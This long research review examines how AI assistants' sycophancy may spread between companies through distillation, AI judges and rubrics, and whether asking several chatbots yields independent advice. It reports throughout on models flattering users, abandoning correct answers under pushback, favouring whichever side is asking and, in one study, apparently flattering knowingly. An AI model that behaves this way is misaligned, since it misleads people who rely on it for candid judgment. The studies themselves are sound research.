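Blank and colleagues found the same pattern in Tülu 3, whose developers had used a GPT judge and a varied pool of answers. Its rate fell from 11% to 7% during preference training. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

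Variety probably helped because it narrowed the gap in sycophancy between the teachers that wrote the preferred answers and those that wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues averaged the sycophancy rates within each group, and the result for the mixed pool fitted the trend for single pairs of teachers. They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest that a judge selecting from a large pool is a realistic way to do this.

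A large pool doesn't guarantee that different companies' assistants will differ. If every developer draws on the same 23 models, their student models will share whatever habits remain after averaging. Blank and colleagues also noticed that more capable models are often more sycophantic. Since a judge tends to prefer capable models' answers, even a mixed pool can lean slightly towards compliance.

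### Two findings about the same model

Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 was already sycophantic before preference training, while Blank and colleagues found that its sycophancy more than doubled during that stage. The findings are compatible because the two teams applied different kinds of pressure.

The usual objections in Blank and colleagues' test say the answer is wrong without suggesting another. The team also tried six objections that named a wrong option, and reported these separately.

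| Objection to a correct answer | OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 3 after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, escalating rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% |

OLMo 3 almost always gave in when the user named a wrong option, even before preference training, so training could hardly raise the rate. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, including ones with justifications and citations. These are probably closer to naming a wrong answer than to asking "Are you sure?" Preference training seems to have made OLMo 3 give in under less pressure, and a test that applies strong pressure would mostly miss this.

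The questions and measures also differ. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, let the model answer freely, and had an AI judge assess the replies. Blank and colleagues used questions that even the weakest model in the study could answer, and required a single letter in reply to the objection. A model limited to one letter can't keep its answer while acknowledging the user's point, so this format may exaggerate how often it would back down in an ordinary conversation.

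For Tülu 3, the two teams agree that preference training slightly reduced sycophancy in response to objections. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the developers' data, which fits Blank and colleagues' explanation.

Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results don't show how readily models approve of a user's conduct in a quarrel. OLMo 3's score on ELEPHANT, which does test this, rose mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Other companies' models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so distillation may have contributed at that stage too, although neither study can show whether it did.

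### When a judge's instructions reward agreement

Developers usually give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and harmless-sounding criteria can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that people generally want in an assistant. From 3,602 candidates, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

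They then asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For comparison, each value had a second rubric that favored its opposite.

The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for each of the 40 rubrics. In every training step, the model wrote several answers to a request, the judge scored them, and training made answers with above-average scores more likely. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement in test cases was 39.88% for models trained to show the values and 36.93% for models trained to suppress them. The difference of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it had the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, about six points.

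Models trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so stressing the values added only about two points. The gap grew from 1.07 points at step 250 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

We can't infer from this experiment how much flattery real judges cause, because the researchers looked for values that would show an effect. Twenty randomly selected values produced gaps in both directions. But the experiment suggests how separate companies could make the same mistake. If several of them ask the same model to turn "be supportive" into a rubric, they may all get one that treats disagreement as a fault.

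### Judges that favor their own students

A judge may also reward answers because they resemble its own. Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for the advantage a student gets when its judge is related to its teacher. The judge and the teacher may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then asked the three teachers to compare the resulting students.

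Their score measures how much more often a judge prefers its own student than the two judges in a pair do on average. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that student in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The score is the average of this figure for the two judges, each measured on its own student.

| Pair of teachers, each also a judge | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
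|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row may be discouraging for anyone hoping to make assistants more varied. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may score this way because they have much the same preferences among answers. If so, replacing one with the other would give a developer little independence, even though the models come from different companies.

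Li and colleagues measured preferences between whole answers, not sycophancy, so the favored features may have been stylistic, such as layout or wording. But the bias was stronger for subjective questions, which include most requests for personal advice. When a developer uses one model to write example answers and later to judge the student model's attempts, the judging will tend to reinforce habits the student learned from the examples, which could include a flattering tone.

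### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In some experiments, student models have picked up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original demonstration, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes started to express a love of cats.

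Cloud and colleagues did not observe this subliminal learning when teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained models from which developers build assistants. It therefore matters mainly when a company trains a small assistant from a larger model in the same family, or when several developers start from the same open model. It probably doesn't explain flattery shared by, say, Claude and Gemini.

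The effect may be narrower still. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results.

The transfer that Blank and colleagues found is more relevant to rival companies because it occurred between unrelated models. Their teachers included Qwen and Llama models, and the student was OLMo 3. Unlike the number sequences, though, the teachers' answers were ordinary text, and their tone or phrasing may have carried hints of compliance that the researchers' checks missed.

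### What companies and governments said in 2026

Whether these channels matter for commercial assistants depends partly on how much companies learn from each other's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model.

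In a second statement in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it said had used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also said that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and Xiaomi had used Claude as a judge.

In the same statement, Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This forwarding is a more direct threat to second opinions, because a person who asked Claude a question and then tried Moonshot's Kimi for an independent view could have received Claude's opinion twice.

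The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations that month in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named six companies and said that these had extracted material from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a common practice that American companies use too (quoted in Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

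American companies have used distillation. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk testified in court that his company had done so to some extent. His admission about his own company is stronger evidence than Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, which are based on its own records that outsiders can't inspect.

These reports show that distillation between companies happens, but not that it spreads flattery. Anthropic says the campaigns were mainly aimed at skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that student models can pick up compliance from unrelated material, but their students learned from contrasts between two teachers, whereas much of the reported copying was imitation.

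Distillation can also form chains. OLMo 3 was trained on output from Qwen3-32B, and Anthropic says that later versions of Qwen were trained on output from Claude. A developer that trains a model on output from one of those later versions might pass on Claude's habits without using Claude itself.

### What would show that assistants share flattery this way

We still lack a measurement of how strongly different assistants' flattery errors correlate, and this is needed first. It should adjust for conversations that tend to draw flattery from every model. If pairs of assistants with a known link, such as a shared teacher model, still showed a higher correlation than other pairs, the link would be a plausible cause.

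Average agreement rates can't establish whether one model learned flattery from another. In Parikh's test of everyday decisions, changing a neutral question to one ending in "right?" reduced agreement by about 30 percentage points in both Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The average reduction was only seven points, so we might expect this resemblance if Kimi had learned from Claude. But the same change slightly raised agreement in DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek has also been accused of copying Claude. It reduced agreement by 19 points in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but by only two in xAI's Grok 4.6. Nobody outside these companies knows which models' answers were used to train which version, so we can't infer much from either the match or the mismatches.

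Researchers would therefore also need training records. A company could disclose which models wrote its example answers, which models judged them, and what rubrics the judges used, or it could show the records to an auditor in confidence. Even the companies may not know every model that contributed to their training data, because the web text they collect contains other models' output and some data vendors sell saved conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from such vendors.

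Researchers could test the cause directly by training copies of each of two unrelated base models with the same teacher or with different teachers, then checking whether sharing a teacher makes the students flatter in the same cases. Blank and colleagues have already done much of this work. They trained both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 with the same pair of Qwen teachers and tested them on the same 1,000 questions. They reported how often each student gave up a correct answer, but the same results could show how often both did so on the same question. Repeating the experiment with accounts of quarrels instead of exam questions would bring it closer to the advice people seek.

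## Whether asking several chatbots gives independent opinions

Suppose the teenager from the quarrel about dinner no longer trusts just one chatbot and consults three, from three companies. The models' errors probably already overlap. Consulting them can increase the overlap, depending on what the teenager tells the chatbots, whether each has access to the others' answers, and how somebody combines the results.

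### What every chatbot knows about the asker

All three chatbots get the teenager's version of the evening. They may also have information about the teenager, because many assistants store a user profile or earlier conversations and add them to each new question.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of this background with 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without the background, and compared how often the replies agreed inappropriately. The long conversations in the table ran to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 24,000 words.

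| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person asking | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

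A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to details that fitted the person asking. A matching profile increased agreement by anywhere from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. If the teenager's three chatbots all have such a profile, it will probably push them in the same direction by different amounts. The results don't show whether the extra agreement occurred on the same messages in different models.

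The asker's tone can have a larger effect than the profile. When the models had no background on the asker, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from people who seemed open to it. A teenager who adds "and don't lecture me" to the story and pastes it into three chatbots gives all of them the same cue to hold back disagreement.

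These figures come from a stress test with invented people and tidy profiles. A real assistant's memory is often sparse or out of date, so the seven-point figure is not an estimate of memory's effect in everyday use.

### Telling the chatbot which side is yours

A model can also lean towards the asker when it has been given both sides. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about washing up straight after a meal. Each dispute had two accounts based on the same facts. The model was always given both accounts in full, and the researchers changed only which one was labelled "my side" and which came first. They then recorded whether the model sided with "you" or "them".

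Moving the label "my side" from one account to the other changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with that account by 9.34 on average, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against someone into odds of more than 100 to 1 in their favor. The other model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, shifted by 16.1 and favored the user in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not solve the problem. Qwen still favored the user heavily, and GPT-4.1 became biased against the user instead. Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine they didn't know, reduced GPT-4.1's bias but did not remove it.

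Hiding which side was the user's reduced the bias much more than any instruction did. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of each model the same two accounts, labeled with random letters such as "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed the copy's verdict to the model that knew which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes flatter knowingly, though a model might also treat the copy's verdict as one more opinion to weigh against its own.

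A person can skip that last stage by reading the blinded verdict directly. A model that doesn't know which party is asking can't favor that party for asking. But a teenager who writes both accounts will probably tell one of them better, and the model can still favor that one.

Instructions worked better in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), which measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the wording of a question pushed them towards or away from a claim. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. The shift fell to nearly zero when the models had to work out what they would answer if the question had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence.

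The two studies may differ because Bhalla and Gligorić let the models reason through the opposite case, whereas Christian and Mazor required a one-word verdict. Ignoring the slant of a question may also be easier than ignoring who is asking it. In either case, asking a chatbot to be honest has less effect than a user might expect.

### Showing one chatbot another's answer

If the teenager dislikes the first chatbot's answer, they might ask the second, "Another AI says I was wrong. Is it right?" The second chatbot then has to respond to the first opinion as well as the quarrel.

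Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, studied what happens to a model's correct answer when the model is told that another assistant disagrees. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it of the disagreement without giving a reason. In one version, they described the other assistant as a specialist in the field.

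Disagreement from the supposed specialist reduced accuracy in all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the other assistant had no title. Anonymous disagreement, however, reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy slightly more than disagreement from the supposed specialist did.

Reconsidering can also correct mistakes, so Tang and Lin worked out when it pays. If a is the share of first answers that are right, a model gains accuracy only when:

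(rate of changing wrong answers) / (rate of changing right answers) > a / (1 − a)

If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then abandons nine of those right answers (10%), it has to correct nine of its ten mistakes (90%) to break even. Most of the commercial models would have needed to change wrong answers five to nine times as readily as right ones to maintain their accuracy, but the actual ratio was only 1.1 to 2.9. Claude Opus 4.8, which Tang and Lin tested on a smaller set of questions, was the only model whose accuracy did not fall.

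So if the second chatbot agrees with the first after hearing its verdict, the teenager learns little from the agreement. English breast screening has a similar problem when the second reader can see that the first has recalled a woman for more tests. The experiment used questions whose answers were in the excerpt. A model may be even easier to sway about a quarrel, where nothing it has been given settles the matter.

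### Letting the chatbots discuss the question

Some systems have models discuss a question before they give a joint answer. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reports how models' votes changed after they consulted in this way on medical exam questions. Three copies of a model, each in the role of a different specialist, first answered separately. A coordinator then summarized their analyses in a short report, and each copy read the report and voted again. The researchers tested three openly available models this way, on an American exam and a Vietnamese one.

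On the American exam, the share of questions with a unanimous vote rose from between 56% and 90%, depending on the model, to between 84% and 97%. Unanimous answers became 2 to 9 percentage points less accurate on that exam and 4 to 11 points less accurate on the Vietnamese exam.

Low agreement also became a poor sign of a wrong answer after the discussion. Suppose someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and guesses that the one with less agreement is wrong, counting a tie as half a correct guess. They would be correct 62% to 69% of the time using the votes from before the discussion, but only 54% to 57% of the time using the votes from after it, close to the 50% expected by chance.

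This happened because dissenters changed their votes whether or not they were right. When two copies agreed and the third disagreed, a mistaken dissenter joined the majority in 63% to 78% of cases, and a correct one in 59% to 72%. In a simulation where only mistaken dissenters changed their votes, the bet still won 61% to 68% of the time. Discussion can therefore increase agreement without hiding errors, provided the people or models with good reasons keep their positions.

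On the Vietnamese exam, Nguyen and colleagues also tried a panel of three different models, which is closer to what the teenager has.

| | Three copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before discussion | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| Unanimous answers that were right, before | 79.8% | 86.3% |
| Unanimous after discussion | 94.9% | 78.9% |
| Unanimous answers that were right, after | 72.7% | 73.5% |
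| All questions with a unanimous wrong answer, before | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| All questions with a unanimous wrong answer, after | 25.9% | 20.9% |

Before the discussion, the different models rarely agreed on a wrong answer. Some of their advantage over the three copies comes from agreeing less often overall, since the questions on which three unlike models agree are probably easier. After the discussion, their unanimous answers were hardly more reliable than those of the three copies. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1% as it adopted the others' answers. Having different companies' chatbots confer can therefore lose much of the benefit of asking more than one.

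Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a broader audit, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They used 14,400 cases to examine six medical systems in which several models confer. In 98.4% of cases, a model at some point repeated its earlier view instead of going back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the system gave weight to a model's assigned role instead of checking the evidence, and in 5.1% an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

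Zhu and colleagues' last figure is a share of all cases, including those with no correct minority to suppress, so it is not directly comparable with the higher figure in the other study, where 59% to 72% of correct dissenters gave way. An AI auditor identified the failures. When its judgments were compared with those of a panel of medical experts, its false alarms far outnumbered the failures it missed, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

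### What a merging model does with dissent

The teenager could instead use a model council, a product that puts one question to several models and compares or merges their answers. The version from Perplexity, an AI search company, sends a question to three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. According to AiNews' *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*, another model then compares the answers, resolves conflicts and writes a single answer that shows where the three models agreed and disagreed.

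Microsoft offers a similar mode, also called Model Council, in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. It runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question and keeps both full reports. A third component, called a judge model, then summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes that the other does not (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft's blog).

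In both products the models answer separately, which avoids the problems of a discussion. But someone who reads only the merged text relies on one more model to combine the answers, and that model may share the others' tendencies. Suppose two models tell the teenager that the anger is understandable, and a third asks whether the mother had mentioned her plans that morning. A merged answer might say that the models broadly agree and reduce the third response to "though communication matters", leaving out the question that could have changed the teenager's mind.

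Following the majority can be just as harmful. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the model that gave the final answer returned the most common revised vote on 90% to 99% of questions. If advisers approve as easily as the flatterers in the earlier calculation, two approvals and one objection mean that the asker is probably wrong, so a summary that reports "two out of three agree with you" would wrongly suggest that the asker is right.

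Microsoft has published accuracy figures for a different mode, Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model, and 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth. GPT-5.2 did the grading, and Critique uses OpenAI models, so the grader may have favored text similar to its own. The result still suggests that one model can improve a report by reviewing another's draft, but the reader gets only the improved report, not a second opinion.

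gauravanand gives no such figures for Council, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether any model council flatters less than its members do. Testing the members' own apps would not settle it. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties in about 20% of conflicts when they reached it through the interface for software developers, compared with 45% in the consumer app. DeepSeek's rate went the other way, from 82% to 43%. A council that reaches models through developers' interfaces may therefore get different flattery from what users of the same models' apps receive.

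### When separate answers beat one model

Separate answers are most useful for spotting a likely mistake. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B each name an answer, without reasoning or discussion. The bet on disagreement, applied to errors in the panel's final answer, won 63% to 70% of the time on the American exam. That was about as good as using the first votes of three specialists, but needed only two short answers.

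The improvement in the answer itself is less certain. The Amazon panel of 21 judges beat its best member by about three points, while Kohli's panel of nine gained almost nothing. On the Vietnamese exam, at least one of the three different models was initially right on 85.7% of questions, compared with 79.7% for three copies of one model. But the mixed panel did not always choose the right answer when one of its models had given it. Its final accuracy was only 69.7%, lower than the 71.9% that Qwen reached when the researchers sampled it five times and took its most common answer.

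Asking a chatbot the same question several times removes some of its random errors but seems less likely to correct for flattery. Klem and Peters gave each app each pair of stories three times, always in new conversations. In 91% of cases, all three attempts gave the same result on whether the app had cleared both parties. If the teenager's first chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, pressing "regenerate" will probably produce another answer that takes the teenager's side.

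A different model probably has a better chance of objecting, especially one that flatters less often.

### A consultation step by step

The teenager can keep the chatbots' answers more independent by changing how the questions reach them. Some evidence supports the individual steps below, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on real quarrels.

**The teenager asks each chatbot separately**, in a new conversation with any memory turned off, and doesn't mention what the others said. The tests of profiles and of disagreeing assistants support this step, as do the medical votes, which were most informative before the discussion. The same precautions may reduce flattery in a family quarrel, but this is an inference.

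The teenager could restate the quarrel neutrally: "Person D is fifteen and expected dinner at home. Person Q, D's parent, went for drinks with coworkers and had not arranged any food. D got angry. What should each of them have done differently?" Christian and Mazor tested neutral labels on two models, using accounts that researchers had written from agreed facts. That the labels also help when one of the parties writes the account is an inference. The last question, which allows both people to be partly at fault, is also a guess at good practice.

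**Give the other party's version.** In another new conversation, the teenager tells the story as the mother would, in the first person. Researchers have tested this retelling thoroughly as a way to detect flattery, though they used other people's quarrels and had a model rewrite them. They have not tested whether it leads people to better decisions. The results might look like this:

| Chatbot | Teenager's version | Mother's version | What the teenager can conclude |
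|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clears the teenager | Clears the mother | The verdict depends on who is asking, so it says little about the quarrel |
| B | Faults both | Faults both | The verdict is consistent |
| C | Clears the teenager | Faults the mother | The verdict is consistent and favors the teenager |

Counting only the first column would give the teenager a majority of two to one, but without chatbot A, the other two disagree. An answer that passes this check is worth reading but may still be wrong. Chatbot C, for instance, could consistently expect too much of parents in general.

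If the teenager finds it too hard to write the mother's version, they can ask each chatbot to work out what it would say if the question had leaned the other way. Bhalla and Gligorić's results support this for slanted wording, but extending it to quarrels is an inference.

**Reading the dissent before any summary may help.** The teenager reads chatbot B's full answer first because it contains the objection. Users of Microsoft's Council can likewise open both reports before the summary. I infer the benefit of this order from the calculation about flattery and from the medical tests, where discussion hid disagreement.

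If the first answers agree, there is little reason to have the chatbots confer. When Nguyen and colleagues skipped the discussion on questions where the first three votes were unanimous, final accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure's. If the answers differ, the teenager can look for the fact or value that the answers depend on. Chatbot B may assume that the mother had said she would be late, and chatbot C that she hadn't. The teenager can find out which is true by asking the mother, but not by asking a fourth chatbot.

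## How people weigh several AI opinions

Even if the teenager's three chatbots made unrelated mistakes, their answers would help only if the teenager weighed them sensibly. People can lose the benefit of several opinions by treating a repeated opinion as a new one, or by keeping whichever answer they like best.

### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 348 online workers in Japan used advice from AI panels. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants first answered alone, then read the panel's predictions with short explanations and gave a final answer. In the main study, 260 of the participants had one, three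 or five advisers.

Participants were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice, and every adviser was right 70% of the time. In the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for people with one. In the dating task, the median was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The typical participant in the dating task would have done better by copying a single adviser every time.

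The table shows how often participants switched to the panel's majority answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three advisers, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |

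A single dissenter in a panel of five clearly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not significantly on the income task. Participants still became more accurate after seeing a 4–1 split, but not after a 3–2 split, when they also became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions.

If advisers are equally accurate and err independently, opposing votes cancel out. A 3–2 majority is then as strong evidence as one adviser's opinion, and a 4–1 majority is as strong as a unanimous panel of three. Yet in all three tasks, participants switched less often for a 3–2 majority than for a lone adviser, so they seem to have given dissent more weight than this arithmetic justifies. Some of their hesitation was probably reasonable, because cases that divide a panel tend to be harder.

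Unanimity had the opposite effect. When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it in only 21% of cases on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When only two were wrong, they kept it in 60% to 75% of cases. Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance, but whether it was a mistake depends on how far the advisers' errors overlapped. If three advisers with unrelated errors all disagree with someone who is right 64% of the time, there is about an 88% chance that the advisers are right, so adopting their answer is sensible. If the three always err together, the chance is only 57%.

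The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were equally accurate but differed in their individual predictions. Commercial chatbots may well differ less from one another, as the nine in Kohli's panel did. A unanimous answer from chatbots would then deserve less deference than one from an equally accurate but more varied panel, though people may not adjust for this.

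Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or switching in another group of 88 people.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping information as if it were independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it by asking participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held.

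Four computers made separate estimates. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly and learned about the other three through intermediaries. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates unchanged. For the other group, each intermediary averaged its computer's estimate with the first computer's, so the first estimate influenced every number participants saw.

In one round of a later variant, the four computers' estimates were 1,989, 781, 440 and 2,285, which average 1,374. The intermediaries averaged each of the last three estimates with the first, so participants saw 1,989, 1,385, 1,214.5 and 2,137, which average 1,681. Simply averaging the displayed numbers can mislead participants because it gives the first computer five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. A participant can recover each hidden estimate by doubling the intermediary's number and subtracting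 the first estimate (2 × 1,385 − 1,989 = 781).

Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap between reports, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. Tripling the stakes barely changed the result, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to the correct answer and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

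*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. In a simpler version of the task, the median neglect score fell to zero, and drawing attention to the overlap and the original estimates also had a large effect. Participants knew exactly how each intermediary produced its number. The teenager has a harder problem because nobody tells them how much training text or how many teacher models the chatbots share, so they can't correct for the overlap.

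People make a similar error with written claims. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a consensus from a single source as in one from several independent sources.

Later research suggests that missing information partly causes the error. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues in which people read tweets about a claim. When the relationship between the sources was clear, people found independent agreement more convincing than repetition, but they still gave repetition some weight. Alister, Perfors and Ransom likewise argue in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* that people take independence into account when they can see why it matters.

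### More confident and less accurate

Agreement can raise people's confidence even when they know the opinions were selected to match their own. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods, such as a cup of yogurt, and then showed them three other people's estimates. Participants read on half of the trials that these were drawn at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they came from the estimates closest to their own.

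Participants became more confident after seeing the estimates selected for closeness, but not after seeing the random ones. Given the option, they bet on their final answers 58% of the time with the selected estimates and 42% with the random ones, according to results quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Echo Chamber Confidence*. Yet Yaniv and colleagues found that the random estimates led to more accurate answers.

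The selected estimates contained little information, because a pool of 100 will usually include a few close to almost any plausible guess. From the random ones, participants could learn that their guess was far from what most people thought. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people notice whether opinions agree but pay too little attention to how they were obtained.

A flattering chatbot can fit its answer to the opinion the user has already expressed, so it can produce this effect without a pool of opinions. If three chatbots do this, the teenager will see three similar opinions and may feel surer than after hearing three candid ones that conflict.

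### Agreement between two outputs of one model

The same problem can arise within a single AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both. Half of the participants saw only the verdict based on both, and the rest saw all three.

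The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore unrelated to accuracy, but participants still responded to it.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: participant follows correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: participant rejects wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
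| Verdicts disagree: participant follows correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: participant rejects wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing participants that the verdicts agreed made them more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing them that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect. Overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

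Participants had some reason to treat agreement as evidence, since it often is outside an experiment, and they received no feedback that could have taught them it meant nothing here. But both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement would have been weak confirmation even in an ordinary sample of cars. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because they rest on only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with disagreeing ones.

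In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, by contrast, disagreement changed people's decisions. Their participants saw separate advisers, whereas the car buyers saw two partial assessments and a combined verdict that may have seemed to settle the matter. If that explains the difference, a merged answer could weaken the effect of disagreement even when users can see it. But responding to disagreement does not always lead to better decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues (2024) in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI's advice whether or not the advice was correct.

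### Whether people learn that an assistant is unreliable

Someone who knew which chatbot had given bad advice could give it less weight. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this from experience. Psychology students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for each time and allowed it to lie.

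In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some experiments also had a mixed group. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how often the model persuaded the student in the fifth conversation.

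| Student's original answer and feedback | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
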